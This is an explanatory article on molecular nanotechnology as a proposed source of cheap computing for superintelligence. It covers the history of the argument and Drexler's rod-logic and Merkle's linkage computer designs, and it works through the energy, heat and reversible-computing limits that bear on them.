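# Molecular nanotechnology as a source of cheap computing for building superintelligence

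## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which machines would put nearly every atom of a large, complex product in a specified place. Nobody has built such machines. Since the 1980s, a small circle of engineers and futurists has argued that computers made this way would be so powerful and cheap that human-level artificial intelligence would follow, and then superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field.

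### Building with single atoms

To make a long molecule, a chemist ordinarily mixes the ingredients in a liquid, where they drift about and join when they happen to meet the right way round. The chemist has only limited control over what joins to what. In *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book that made molecular nanotechnology popular, Drexler contrasted this with the ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins. A ribosome joins amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies, much as an old machine tool cut metal to the instructions on a paper tape. For Drexler, this showed that molecular machines could in principle follow a program to build complex molecules, because ribosomes already do. He expected engineers to begin with proteins, then use protein machines to make machines of tougher materials, and eventually to have tools that could lay down carbon atoms in layers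 to form diamond.

The proposal's central chemical step is mechanosynthesis. A tool carries a reactive fragment of a molecule to a chosen spot on the workpiece and presses it there until a bond forms, then leaves the fragment behind and returns with another. In a cell, molecules meet through random collisions and stick if their shapes match, whereas in mechanosynthesis the tool's position determines which molecules bond. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* describes Drexler's approach as essentially mechanical, with hard materials like diamond in place of the soft ones of biology. He worked out the technical side in a second book, *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail* summarises the book as arguing that a "molecular assembler" could build motors and gears out of diamond-like carbon.

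A nanofactory is a hypothetical machine that contains many such tools and uses them to make products, including parts for more nanofactories. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* describes it as an automated factory, with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, that is a million times smaller than usual and works a million times faster. The speed follows from the size, because an arm a million times shorter has a millionth of the distance to cover and, at the same tip speed, finishes a million times as many strokes in the same time. The idea grew out of the free-standing assembler of 1986, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes as a factory smaller than a cell. Drexler's example of an assembler has a million atoms and up to ten thousand moving parts, or about a hundred atoms per part, and its outer arms build copies of the whole machine.

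The copying matters because one device that size can't make anything useful. A kilogram of carbon holds about 5 × 10^25 atoms, enough for 5 × 10^19 such assemblers. Making that many from a single assembler takes 66 doublings.

The word "nanotechnology" is now usually used much more broadly than Drexler used it. He treated it as interchangeable with "molecular technology" and classed silicon chips, like flint axes, as "bulk technology". Chip factories add atoms to a crystal in bulk and pattern them with light, and each transistor of the 1980s still held trillions of atoms. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative's definition, as relayed by TV Azteca's *¿De átomos a curar el cáncer?* (2026), covers structures that have at least one dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres and exploit quantum effects. That includes much of materials science and today's chips. According to the essay *Drexler's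 Nanotech Forecast*, atomically precise assembly was the standard meaning for about a decade, until more mainstream authorities co-opted the term. Physics World calls the work on near-term products "evolutionary" and Drexler's goal "radical".

News of the evolutionary kind can be mistaken for evidence of the radical kind. Zewe (2026), in *Turning molecules into reliable electronic devices*, reports that MIT researchers can now put molecular materials into nanoscale electronic devices without damaging the materials. This could well help computing, but it is a long way from a general-purpose machine that builds by placing atoms. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) is closer to the radical kind. It covers a preprint on placing carbon atoms with extreme precision, but adds that forty years after Drexler's book, his vision remains far from reality. A longtime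 admirer of the book writes in the notebook entry *Nanotechnology* (1995, updated July 2026) that molecular technology keeps improving, but through wet, chemical methods that look little like Drexler's rigid machines.

### The argument in six premises

The argument is usually met in pieces, with one author supplying the physics and another the brain. Put together, it has six premises.

1. Molecular computers would do far more computing than silicon chips per watt and per unit of volume.
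2. Engineers can build them.
3. They would be cheap, since nanofactories would make them and would also make more nanofactories.
4. A mind needs no more computing than such machines would supply.
5. Somebody can turn the computing into a mind. One way is brain emulation, or "uploading": software that reproduces a particular brain's functioning from a detailed scan. Another is a program that learns. The crudest is search, which means trying out enormous numbers of candidate programs until one of them works.
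6. The molecular route would matter before some other route had already done the job.

All six must hold for the boldest conclusion, that molecular nanotechnology will be what brings about superintelligence. Concluding that superintelligence would also arrive suddenly requires the hardware to come before the software, so that unused computing power (a "hardware overhang") is already available when the right program is developed.

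Weaker versions of the claim need fewer premises, so they can survive a refutation of the strongest version. Claiming only that a civilisation with mature nanotechnology could run artificial minds requires no premise about cost or timing, and requires molecular computers to be better than silicon only if silicon would not have been enough. Claiming that these minds would be fast and numerous does require premises about efficiency and cost, but still not timing. If ordinary chips produce a superintelligence first, the premises about timing, what a mind needs and how to make one are no longer necessary. The premises about feasibility, efficiency and cost would still support the conclusion that molecular computers could make the existing mind much faster or run far more copies of it.

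If a mind needs little computing, molecular machines are more likely to supply enough, but silicon is also more likely to get there first. If a mind needs a vast amount, silicon may never supply it, but molecular machines may not either. The full argument is therefore strongest when the requirement is too high for conventional chips to meet at an affordable price but within reach of molecular machines. Much of the disagreement over chip forecasts and estimates of the brain's computing power is about whether that range exists and how wide it is.

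### From *Engines of Creation* to the essays of 2008

The complaint that AI lacked computing power is older than the proposal to solve the problem with nanotechnology. In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec argued, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, that the machines AI researchers used were still a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at the things people are specially wired for. He thought that wishful thinking had led the field to ignore this. Molecular computing was also already a separate area of research by 1986, when Drexler pointed to researchers at IBM and the US Naval Research Laboratory who were working towards molecular switches and memory devices, and to a reported Japanese programme on self-assembling molecular computers.

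Drexler joined the two lines of thought. In the fifth chapter of his book, on thinking machines, he argued that molecular tools would let researchers find out how the parts of the brain work, and that engineers could then imitate those parts in hardware about a million times faster. Influence ran the other way too. As Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* recalls, the book also expected automated design systems to make possible nanosystems too complex for human designers, whether or not those systems had human-level intelligence. (The Foresight Institute is the organisation that Drexler chaired to prepare the world for nanotechnology.)

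Moravec reviewed the book in the October 1986 issue of *Technology Review* (*Book Review*, 1986), but he based his own forecasts on the falling price of ordinary computers. For *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations per second. As he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he plotted the historical fall in the cost of computing and predicted that a $10,000 machine would reach that figure by about 2020 or 2030.

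The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made the boldest estimate of the period in Foresight's newsletter, where he wrote that a single desktop computer could have abilities equivalent to those of a billion to a trillion human beings, given software to exploit it. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989) estimated the brain's raw power at between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. The desktop computer would perform 10^25 gate operations per second, which Merkle thought a mature nanotechnology would surely allow. He granted that the software remained a major challenge. He expected conventional hardware to overtake a single brain soon, because IBM was already building a machine for 10^12 floating-point operations per second. In his account, nanotechnology would then supply a further factor of a billion. Three years later, *Nanosystems* gave some engineering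 support to this kind of estimate with a design for a mechanical computer of sliding molecular rods, which Drexler called rod logic.

A decade later, the two best-known papers on hardware for AI hardly used the idea. Bostrom extrapolated Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power every year or two, and concluded that human-equivalent hardware would probably exist before 2025. He mentions molecular nanotechnology in one note in the original paper, as something to consider "in the longer term", along with "maybe quantum computing". Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, also extrapolated the trend and expected cheap machines to have the required power in the 2020s. He mentions single-molecule switches in answering people in the chip industry who feared that progress was about to stop. He lists them among several technologies still in the lab, and says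 they might one day pack a billion times more circuitry into a given volume.

Nanotechnology is a premise in some of these texts and a fallback in others, and imagining each text without it shows which. Bostrom's 1998 paper would keep all its dates. He thought that silicon as then known would reach its physical limit in about 2007, and that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond fifteen years or so, after which a forecaster would have to ask directly what is physically feasible. Molecular computers are part of the answer to that question, so they give some reason to expect the trend to continue, and they play the same role for Moravec. Without nanotechnology, Merkle would lose the billion-person desktop computer, and Drexler's chapter would lose most of its content.

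In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom suggested a different use for nanotechnology, writing that its mature form could enable uploading. An upload on a fast computer would start out as the same mind as the original brain, only faster, and its architecture might then allow further enhancement. In this role, nanotechnology would help turn computing power into a mind, whether or not it also increased the supply of computing power. Bostrom added that molecular nanotechnology had begun to gain momentum and was receiving more funding. Most of that money was probably going to research on nanoscale structures rather than molecular assemblers. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* describes governments betting huge research budgets on nanoscale structures with remarkable properties, and presents Drexler's assemblers as one futurist's vision.

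The inventor Ray Kurzweil saw another use for molecular nanotechnology. According to *The slow road to digital matter*, he expected in 2005 that "full molecular nanotechnology" would arrive around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029, and his case needed the nanotechnology so that a superintelligence could act on the physical world. His forecast could fail on this point without affecting the argument that nanotechnology would provide cheap computing.

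Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, returned the focus to computing in a group of essays in 2008. He described a scenario, which he said he did not believe, where uploaded researchers on molecular hardware start at ten thousand times human speed, live through about a year in each outside hour, and use that time to make themselves faster still. He expected something cruder, called brute-force AI, in which somebody would use the enormous power of nanocomputers to get an AI without understanding why it worked, with catastrophic results. On that view cheap computing is itself a danger, and it matters a great deal which technology comes first.

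### Operations, instructions and FLOP

Some figures in this literature are rates (operations per second) and others are amounts (total operations), and the two are easy to confuse. Running a mind in real time requires a certain rate. Training an AI model requires a certain amount (its "training compute"), which a slow machine with enough memory can deliver by running for longer than a fast one. A computer that performs 10^14 operations per second performs about 3 × 10^21 in a year. Merkle's desktop machine, at 10^25 per second, would perform that many in a third of a millisecond, if operations on the two machines were equally useful.

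The literature is careless about the difference between operations, instructions and FLOPs. An "operation" can be any basic step. For Merkle's machine it is the smallest possible step, in which one logic gate takes in a bit or two and puts out another. An instruction is a command to a processor, such as to add two whole numbers. A FLOP is one floating-point calculation, such as multiplying two numbers that are each stored as a string of digits and an exponent.

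Textbook circuits show roughly how many gate operations an instruction or a FLOP takes. Adding two bits and a carry takes about five gates, so an instruction to add two 32-bit whole numbers takes about 160 gate operations. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers involves multiplying two 24-bit strings of digits. That takes 576 gates to form the partial products and roughly 550 one-bit adders to sum them, or about 3,300 gate operations, not counting exponents and rounding. Both counts also leave out fetching the numbers and the instruction. The ratio of instructions to FLOP isn't fixed. Many current processors can multiply and add sixteen pairs of numbers with a single instruction, which is 32 FLOP, while a simple processor without floating-point circuits needs dozens of instructions for one FLOP.

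Even a single computer can have two very different speed ratings. Moravec notes that Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, processed chess moves at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), while its general-purpose power was only 1,000 MIPS. Bostrom switches between units without a conversion factor. He restates Moravec's instructions as "ops", and in 2005 he does the same with a figure given in flops. He gets his own upper estimate for the brain by multiplying the number of nerve signals per second by the bits each one carries, which measures communication.

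Merkle warned that neither the mip nor the megaflop seemed quite appropriate to the brain. Yet his "billion to a trillion" is what one gets by dividing 10^25 gate operations by 10^16 and by 10^13 brain operations, which treats a gate operation as equal to a brain operation. His high-end figure for the brain counts synapse firings, and his low-end figure counts simple additions. If each firing takes as many gate operations as a floating-point multiplication, and each simple addition takes as many as adding two whole numbers, the desktop computer is equivalent to between 300,000 and six billion people. Those gate counts are only guesses, and less precise arithmetic would lower them.

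The correction barely affects Merkle's conclusion, which has orders of magnitude to spare. It matters far more for predicting the year when computers will match the brain. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, which moves the date by fifteen years if each doubling takes eighteen months.

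## How would a molecular computer work, and how fast would it be?

The best-developed design for a molecular computer is mechanical. Its logic uses stiff rods that slide past and block one another, instead of transistors and electric current. Drexler (1991) worked on the design in *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, his MIT doctoral thesis under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He devoted a chapter of *Nanosystems* to it the following year.

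Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, says that a mechanical nanocomputer would almost certainly be slower than an electronic one, because moving a rod means moving whole atomic nuclei, which are far heavier than electrons. A carbon nucleus has about 22,000 times an electron's mass. A push also travels along a diamond rod at roughly the speed of sound, 10^4 metres per second, while an electrical signal can approach the speed of light. He estimates that the mechanical computer would switch 1,000 to 10,000 times more slowly. Its advantage, which most nanoelectronic designs lack, is that it is easy to understand and model, and works in much the same way at the size of a table as at the size of a molecule.

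Rod logic is therefore best treated as a lower bound on the computing power of molecular machines. If sliding rods would give enormous computing power, a later electronic machine built with the same precision should do at least as well. This reasoning is fair, but the bound holds only if the rods would work at the stated speed and power consumption.

### Rods, knobs and locks

Computing with solid parts is much older than nanotechnology. Freitas traces it to a calculator that Thomas Fowler made from sliding wooden rods in the 1840s. In 1975 Danny Hillis and Brian Silverman built a machine that could play noughts and crosses. It was about two metres across and made entirely of Tinkertoys. These machines show that solid parts can compute, but whether parts a few atoms wide can do so is still an open question.

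In Drexler's version, a rod about a nanometre wide slides along a channel in a solid housing. It has two resting positions, which stand for 0 and 1, and small knobs stick out from its side. A second knobbed rod crosses it at a right angle. When the first rod is in one position, its knob blocks the second rod's knob and the second rod can't move, but when the first rod is in its other position, the path is clear. This crossing, called an interlock, does roughly the job of a transistor, since one signal determines whether another can pass. It takes up about 16 cubic nanometres.

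A NAND gate gives 0 when both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. One way to make it is to run two input rods across an output rod, with the knobs placed so that each input rod blocks the output rod when it is set to 0 but not when it is set to 1. The output rod can then slide only if both inputs are 1. An output rod that has slid counts as 0 and one that has stayed put counts as 1, so the result is NAND. The output rod has more knobs further along its length, where it acts as an input to other rods. Any logic function can be built from NAND gates, so rods could in principle do everything that a chip's logic does.

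The inputs only allow or prevent movement. The force comes from a clock, a set of moving parts with a flywheel to store energy, which pulls each rod through a spring at a fixed moment in the cycle. A free rod slides, while a blocked rod stays put and its spring stretches. When the pull ends, the springs relax and most of the energy returns to the clock. The clock releases the rods in reverse order, so that no input changes while an output still depends on it.

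Larger circuits repeat this pattern in layers. In the processor control circuits that Freitas describes, the input rods move first, then a second bank of rods crossing them tests combinations of inputs, and then a third bank combines the results. Each move takes about 0.1 nanoseconds, so three moves out and three back take about 0.6 nanoseconds. This fits within the 1-nanosecond cycle of a 1 GHz clock.

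A computer also has to store bits after the rods return to their starting positions. Drexler's register stores one bit as the position of a ball in a small chamber, with a barrier that keeps it on the 0 side or the 1 side. To overwrite the bit, the mechanism lowers the barrier, which lets the ball move freely between the two sides. A rod on a spring then pushes the ball to the 0 side. To store a 0, the mechanism raises the barrier again. To store a 1, an input rod first pushes the ball to the 1 side, compressing the spring, and the mechanism then raises the barrier. The energy in the compressed spring can be recovered, but the work of confining the freely moving ball to one side turns into heat. At room temperature, this heat is at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, the Landauer limit for erasing one bit.

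### The benchmark processor

Drexler's headline figures all come from one imagined processor. As Freitas summarises it, the processor has 10^6 interlocks, 10^5 rods and 10^4 registers in a cube about 400 nanometres on a side. It performs about 10^9 instructions per second and uses about 60 nanowatts. The rest is division. The cube's volume is 6.4 × 10^-20 cubic metres, so:

- 10^9 instructions per second in that volume is 1.6 × 10^28 per second per cubic metre;
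- 10^9 instructions per second on 6 × 10^-8 watts is 1.7 × 10^16 per second per watt;
- 6 × 10^-8 watts in that volume is 9.4 × 10^11 watts per cubic metre.

Rounded, these are the figures of 10^28, 10^16 and 10^12 that recur in the literature. A single processor of this kind would be slower than the one in a phone, but it would be so small and need so little power that a machine could contain trillions of them.

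A million interlocks at 16 cubic nanometres each, plus ten thousand registers at 40, would fill about a quarter of the cube, leaving the rest for springs, drives and the flywheel. Freitas gives 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per gate per cycle, so a million gates at 1 GHz would dissipate 13 nanowatts. If every register erased its bit on every cycle, using the theoretical minimum energy, that would add 29 nanowatts. The registers would then produce more heat than the gates, even though there are a hundred times as many gates.

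*Nanomedicine, Volume I* relays a suggestion from Merkle that reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold. On the figures above, ending all erasure would save only about half. The gates would still use 13 nanowatts, more than twenty times what a hundredfold saving would allow, so the rods would also have to move more slowly or with less friction.

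All these numbers are hand calculations from general formulas for stiffness, friction and thermal motion. Nobody has built or measured a rod-logic gate at this scale. The closest thing to a test that Freitas mentions is a reversible mechanical latch about 50 nanometres in size. Researchers made it in 1996, moved it back and forth with the tip of an atomic force microscope, and noted its similarity to one of Drexler's gates. The latch shows that a mechanical switch that small can work, but it isn't evidence for the calculated speed of a billion cycles per second or the calculated energy of 10^-23 joules.

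In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) concluded that the mathematics in Drexler's *Nanosystems* seems to work well enough to be interesting, even if the results would be slower and weaker than Drexler suggests. This is mild support at most for the computer, because the published parts of the chapter-by-chapter review stop well before the chapter on computation.

Freitas equates a billion "operations" per second with about one gigaflop, which is another loose use of units. The conversion isn't absurd, since the design has a million gates and a multiplier needs only a few thousand. But it assumes that the processor finishes one multiplication per cycle and always has the next pair of numbers ready. Keeping those numbers ready depends on memory that isn't on the parts list, because the ten thousand registers hold only 1.25 kilobytes in total.

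### The sugar cube

The best-known version of these figures is for a computer the size of a sugar cube. In his 2003 paper on whether we live in a computer simulation, Bostrom wrote that Drexler had outlined a system of that size, "excluding cooling and power supply", that would perform 10^21 instructions per second. The density above implies ten times as much, since 10^28 per cubic metre is 10^22 per cubic centimetre.

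Cooling accounts for the difference. A cubic centimetre packed solid with these processors would give off nearly a megawatt. *Nanosystems* opens with a list of capabilities that Drexler considered physically possible, which Rintamaki reproduces. The list includes cooling a cubic-centimetre system of about 10^5 watts at room temperature, which is enough for only about a tenth of the processors. Multiplying 10^5 watts by the list's 10^16 instructions per second per watt gives 10^21 instructions per second. This exactly matches the list's figure of 10^15 MIPS for a compact parallel computer, although the list doesn't show the multiplication.

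So the sugar-cube figure already includes a limit on heat removal, despite Bostrom's "excluding cooling". Freitas describes coolant running through a branching network of pipes inside the machine, so Bostrom's phrase presumably refers to the pumps and refrigeration outside it. The cube would need a hundred kilowatts of power and a plant to get rid of the heat.

Because heat limits the number of processors to about 1.7 × 10^12, they fill only a tenth of the cube, and some of the remaining space could hold memory. Freitas gives a density of 10^7 bits per cubic micrometre for arrays of register rods. If such memory filled all the remaining space, with none set aside for pipes, each processor would have about two-thirds of a megabyte. He also describes a molecular tape, wound on spools, that would be a thousand times denser. It would give each processor several hundred megabytes, but the processor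 would have to wait for the tape to wind to the right place before reading a particular number.

Communication is a harder constraint. At 10^4 metres per second, a mechanical signal takes a microsecond, or a thousand clock cycles, to cross the cube. This delay would considerably slow a large program whose parts constantly depend on each other's results, but it would hardly affect a trillion candidate programs tested separately. Electrical or optical links would remove most of the delay, since a signal at 10^8 metres per second crosses a centimetre in a tenth of a nanosecond, but the benchmark figures don't include the volume or power these links would need.

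The smallest unit of computing is the gate operation. The cube performs up to 1.7 × 10^27 of these per second if every gate in every processor works on every cycle. That raw switching rate is about 170 times the 10^25 that Merkle had assumed for his desktop computer in 1989.

### Links and rotary joints

Merkle, Freitas and four colleagues (2019) describe a design without sliding rods in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*. They observe that earlier mechanical computers needed many kinds of parts, such as sliding plates, gears, springs, ratchets and clutches. Each extra kind adds mass and makes the computer harder to manufacture, and many of the contacts cause friction. Their design uses only links, which are stiff bars, and rotary joints, which let two links turn relative to each other in one plane. In a molecular version, the links could be stiff carbon tubes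 and each joint could turn on single chemical bonds, so no surface would slide over another.

The basic unit is a parallelogram with two side links of equal length, hinged to a fixed base at the bottom and to a bar at the top. It can stand upright for 0 or lean to the right for 1. A third link between the base and the bar doesn't affect the motion if it has the same length and angle as the other two. If its angle differs, it would have to swing through a different arc, so the mechanism jams.

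A "lock" deliberately uses the jam. It consists of two parallelograms joined by a single link, which starts out parallel to all the side links. When one parallelogram leans over, the connecting link tilts relative to the other parallelogram and jams it, so either one can move, but never both. The lock does the same job as the interlock, but uses geometry instead of colliding knobs.

The second mechanism, the "balance", is a bar with a joint at each end and one in the middle, like the beam of an old pan balance. The clock pushes on the middle joint. If a lock holds one end still, the other end has to move. When each end is connected to its own lock, the clock's push goes down one path or the other, depending on which lock an earlier signal has set.

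Each bit travels on a pair of links. The first link moves to signal a 0 and the second moves to signal a 1, so a 0 can be distinguished from no signal. In the NAND gate, the two input bits set a group of locks. The clock then pushes on a main balance, and each balance passes the movement on through its unlocked side until it reaches one of the two output links. A chain of similar cells provides memory, because each cell holds its input until the clock copies it to the next. Four cells on a four-phase clock store one bit.

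The clock also keeps large circuits from seizing up. Without it, the first part in a long chain of rigid parts would have to push all the others, and the forces would add up. In this design, a push can travel at most two cells before an engaged lock stops it. Running the clock backwards sends the data backwards through the chain, so the mechanism is physically reversible and can in principle avoid the energy loss that Landauer's principle requires for erasing data.

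The design does not depend on size. Merkle and colleagues show how to make a test version from 3D-printed parts and bolts on pegboard. They estimate that ordinary micromachining could fit the equivalent of Intel's 4004, the first commercial microprocessor, with roughly 2,200 transistors, on a die 2.8 centimetres square. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* estimates that a rod-logic equivalent of the same processor would occupy 36,000 cubic nanometres, a cube 33 nanometres on a side, excluding its power supply and its input and output linkages. Nearly all the advantage over existing technology therefore comes from building with atomic precision rather than from the choice of mechanism. When the 2019 paper appeared, nobody had built a working system with the new approach at any scale.

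### The energy claim for the joints

The case for the molecular version depends on how little friction there is when a joint turns on a chemical bond. Merkle and colleagues use simulations of a small rotor in its housing to estimate that a joint loses about 2.4 × 10^-27 joules to friction when it turns by about a radian (57 degrees) at 100 million cycles per second. A lock has several joints, so they put its loss at roughly ten times that. In earlier work on the design, the group calculated that a complete reversible NAND operation would dissipate 3.9 × 10^-26 joules, about as much as sixteen joints, and claimed an overall efficiency of 10^12 GFLOPS per watt, or 10^21 floating-point operations per joule.

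Friction of this kind is proportional to speed. A joint that turns ten times more slowly loses a tenth as much energy per turn, so ten slow machines could do the work of one fast machine using a tenth of the power. The design's efficiency therefore depends on its clock rate. If the computer were perfectly reversible, it could achieve any desired number of operations per joule by running slowly enough.

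The NAND figure and the overall figure agree if a floating-point operation takes about 25,000 gate operations. That is reasonable, since a bare multiplication takes some 3,300 and the rest could cover exponents, rounding and moving the numbers. But 10^-21 joules for a whole floating-point operation is a third of the Landauer limit for erasing a single bit, so a machine that erased one bit for every three operations would use all of that energy on erasure. The claim therefore requires reversible gates, as well as programs, registers and memory that almost never discard information.

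A still larger gap concerns the energy of motion. To check whether inertia would damage the parts, Merkle and colleagues conservatively assume that half the mass of a lock swings with an amplitude of 10 nanometres at 100 megahertz. The largest force is less than a thousandth of what breaks a carbon bond, so the parts are safe. The same figures give the moving mass a peak kinetic energy of 1.8 × 10^-20 joules, about 700,000 times the friction loss of the lock. The clock has to supply that energy and take it back on every swing. If it recovered 99 per cent, the lost 1 per cent would be several thousand times the joint friction, and more than ten times what Drexler allowed for a rod-logic gate. A smaller swing would help, since the energy falls with the square of the distance, but the headline efficiency would still depend mainly on a nearly lossless clock. The paper doesn't design one. It assumes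 that a clock is present and shows a few ways of generating the signal, such as cams.

The friction figure is also uncertain because the simulated rotor was attached only to its housing. A joint in a working lock connects to other parts, which could increase the drag, or reduce it by holding the rotor steadier. Merkle and colleagues add that neighbouring rotors might disturb one another, which would limit how closely a designer could pack them.

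The newer design is also much bulkier than rod logic. The group's model of a molecular lock has 120,695 atoms and measures about 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres, or 6,000 cubic nanometres, which is nearly four hundred times the volume of a rod-logic interlock. It runs at a tenth of the speed. A cubic centimetre filled with these locks could make about 1.7 × 10^25 lock movements per second, a hundredth of the number of gate operations in the rod-logic sugar cube. But joint friction in the whole block would dissipate less than half a watt, compared with a hundred kilowatts for the rod-logic cube.

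| | Rod logic | Links and rotary joints |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of the basic element | 16 nm³ per interlock | About 6,000 nm³ per lock |
| Clock rate | 1 GHz | 100 MHz |
| Heat per gate operation | 1.3 × 10^-23 J | 3.9 × 10^-26 J |
| Claimed efficiency | 10^16 instructions per joule | 10^21 FLOP per joule |
| Basis | Hand calculation | Simulated joint friction, scaled up by hand |
| Left out of the efficiency | Main memory, links between processors, input and output, error correction, refrigeration | The same, and losses in the clock |

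The two designs differ by a factor of 100,000 in claimed efficiency but only about 300 in heat per gate operation. Part of the remaining difference comes from what each figure counts as an operation. The rod-logic figure is for instructions that each use a full cycle of a million gates, plus the registers, while the later figure is for floating-point operations that each use about 25,000 gates. If the newer design also had to run a million gates per instruction, it would perform 2.6 × 10^19 instructions per joule, one-fortieth of the claimed figure but still about 1,500 times better than rod logic.

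No published design achieves both a density of 10^28 instructions per second per cubic metre and an efficiency of 10^21 operations per joule, so it would be a mistake to combine these figures. The density figure is for small, fast rods that run hot, and the efficiency figure is for large, slow linkages that run cool. An arithmetic operation on the linkages also takes more than one clock cycle. The eight-bit adder needs two full cycles to pass the carry along, so adding two 32-bit numbers the same way would take eight cycles, or 80 nanoseconds. New additions could start before earlier ones had finished, which helps with long lists of independent sums but not with calculations where each step needs the previous result.

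### An electronic alternative

A molecular computer could be electronic instead of mechanical. In 1996 Merkle and Drexler proposed helical logic, in which single electrons move along microscopic helical paths. An electron's presence stands for 1 and its absence for 0. A rotating electric field surrounds the circuit and carries each electron along its helix, much as an Archimedes' screw lifts water. The field supplies both the circuit's power and its clock signal.

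The scheme performs logic at junctions where one helix splits into two beside a neighbouring helix. Electrons repel one another, so an arriving electron takes the far branch if the neighbouring helix holds an electron at that point, and the near branch otherwise. As with the rods, one part controls the movement of another, but no atoms move. The same junction run in reverse merges two paths into one, which makes the logic reversible. The scheme was a theoretical proposal, and it would need wires and insulation built to near-atomic precision.

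Frank (2018), in *Back to the Future*, lists Drexler's mechanical designs among several approaches to reversible computing that looked promising in the 1990s. The others included superconducting devices from Russian and Japanese laboratories and a scheme at Notre Dame for doing logic with single electrons in arrays of quantum dots. Most of these alternatives need no mechanosynthesis, so if one of them succeeded, very efficient computing could arrive without molecular nanotechnology. But reversible logic alone would not make the machines as small as Drexler's or as cheap as a nanofactory might make them.

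## What do energy and heat allow?

A computer turns all the power it draws into heat, so its speed depends on how much heat each operation gives off and how fast that heat can escape. Physics sets a minimum for the heat from erasing a bit. Nobody has found a similar minimum for computing in general, and much of the case for molecular computers depends on this difference.

### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

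The ball in Drexler's register shows where the minimum comes from. With the barrier down, the ball bounces around the whole chamber and pushes on the walls like a single-molecule gas. Its average pressure is kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature and V is the volume. Squeezing the ball into half the chamber takes work against this pressure, and the total work as the volume shrinks from V to V/2 is kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin that is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The ball has no more energy afterwards than before, so all the work goes into the surroundings as heat.

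A cleverer mechanism would not help, for a reason Frank traces to Rolf Landauer's 1961 paper. The laws of physics work backwards, so anyone who knew the complete state of a closed system could calculate its past. Two different pasts therefore can't lead to the same present. But an erased bit ends up as 0 whether it started as 0 or 1, so the difference must survive in the motions of nearby atoms, which nobody can track. Untracked information is entropy, and one bit of it is k ln 2. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T means adding kT ln 2 of heat.

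The argument applies only to steps that lose information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so you can work out its input from its output, and the minimum doesn't apply. A NAND gate gives 1 for three different pairs of inputs, so you can't tell from a 1 which pair went in. Even then, no information is lost while the machine still holds the inputs.

Whether clearing a string of bits must release heat depends on what the machine can do with the string. Frank's *Nanocomputer Systems Engineering* gives the example of an encrypted 10-kilobyte file. Someone without the key can clear it only by pushing 80,000 bits of entropy into the surroundings, which releases at least 2.3 × 10^-16 joules of heat. Someone with the key might find that the file is the first 30,000 or so digits of π, which a short program can produce. Running that program backwards can remove the digits without having to release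 any heat.

Frank and Shukla (2021), in *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, attribute much of the controversy over Landauer's limit to confusion between two processes. Moving a random bit's entropy from the computer into its surroundings needn't increase total entropy, and can be reversed. But a computed bit's value is already determined by other bits in the machine, so discarding it by itself turns known information into unknown information, which does increase total entropy.

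The limit for a whole instruction depends on how many bits the instruction discards. If every register in Drexler's benchmark processor erases its bit on every cycle, the processor discards 10,000 bits per instruction and cannot exceed 3.5 × 10^16 instructions per joule. If it erased only a 32-bit result each time, the limit would be about 10^19. The claimed 10^16 is therefore close to a limit set by this particular design.

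### Computing without erasing

Landauer saw that a computer could put its unwanted results aside instead of erasing them. He thought this only postponed the problem, since the memory would eventually fill up. His younger colleague Charles Bennett found the way out, which is to undo the calculation:

1. Run the program forwards, keeping a record of every step.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory. This loses nothing, because the copy's starting state is known.
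3. Run the program backwards, using the record to undo each step. This returns the working memory to its blank state.

Only the input and the answer remain, and the computer hasn't erased anything.

The basic steps must themselves be reversible. One suitable gate is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and if it starts as 1, it ends up as their NAND. Any logic circuit can be built from NAND gates, and therefore from Toffoli gates. Frank notes that researchers working on quantum computing have already made such gates from single molecules.

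Rod logic undoes its steps mechanically when the clock releases the rods in reverse order, so the gates don't have to erase information. A gate can therefore give off 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, less than 0.5% of the Landauer limit, without breaking any physical law. The processor erases information in its registers.

Bennett's method needs extra time and memory. A program of a million steps takes two million, plus the copying, and needs memory for a million records. Splitting the program into a thousand segments saves most of that memory. The computer runs one segment, saves a snapshot of the result, undoes the segment to clear its records, and goes on to the next. At the end it goes through the segments again in reverse order to remove the snapshots. This way, it stores only a thousand records and a thousand snapshots at once, but takes about four million steps. Bennett and others worked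 out similar schemes that are more efficient.

### The price of speed

Reversible logic avoids the minimum heat of kT ln 2 per erased bit, but the parts still produce heat from friction, which falls in proportion to their speed.

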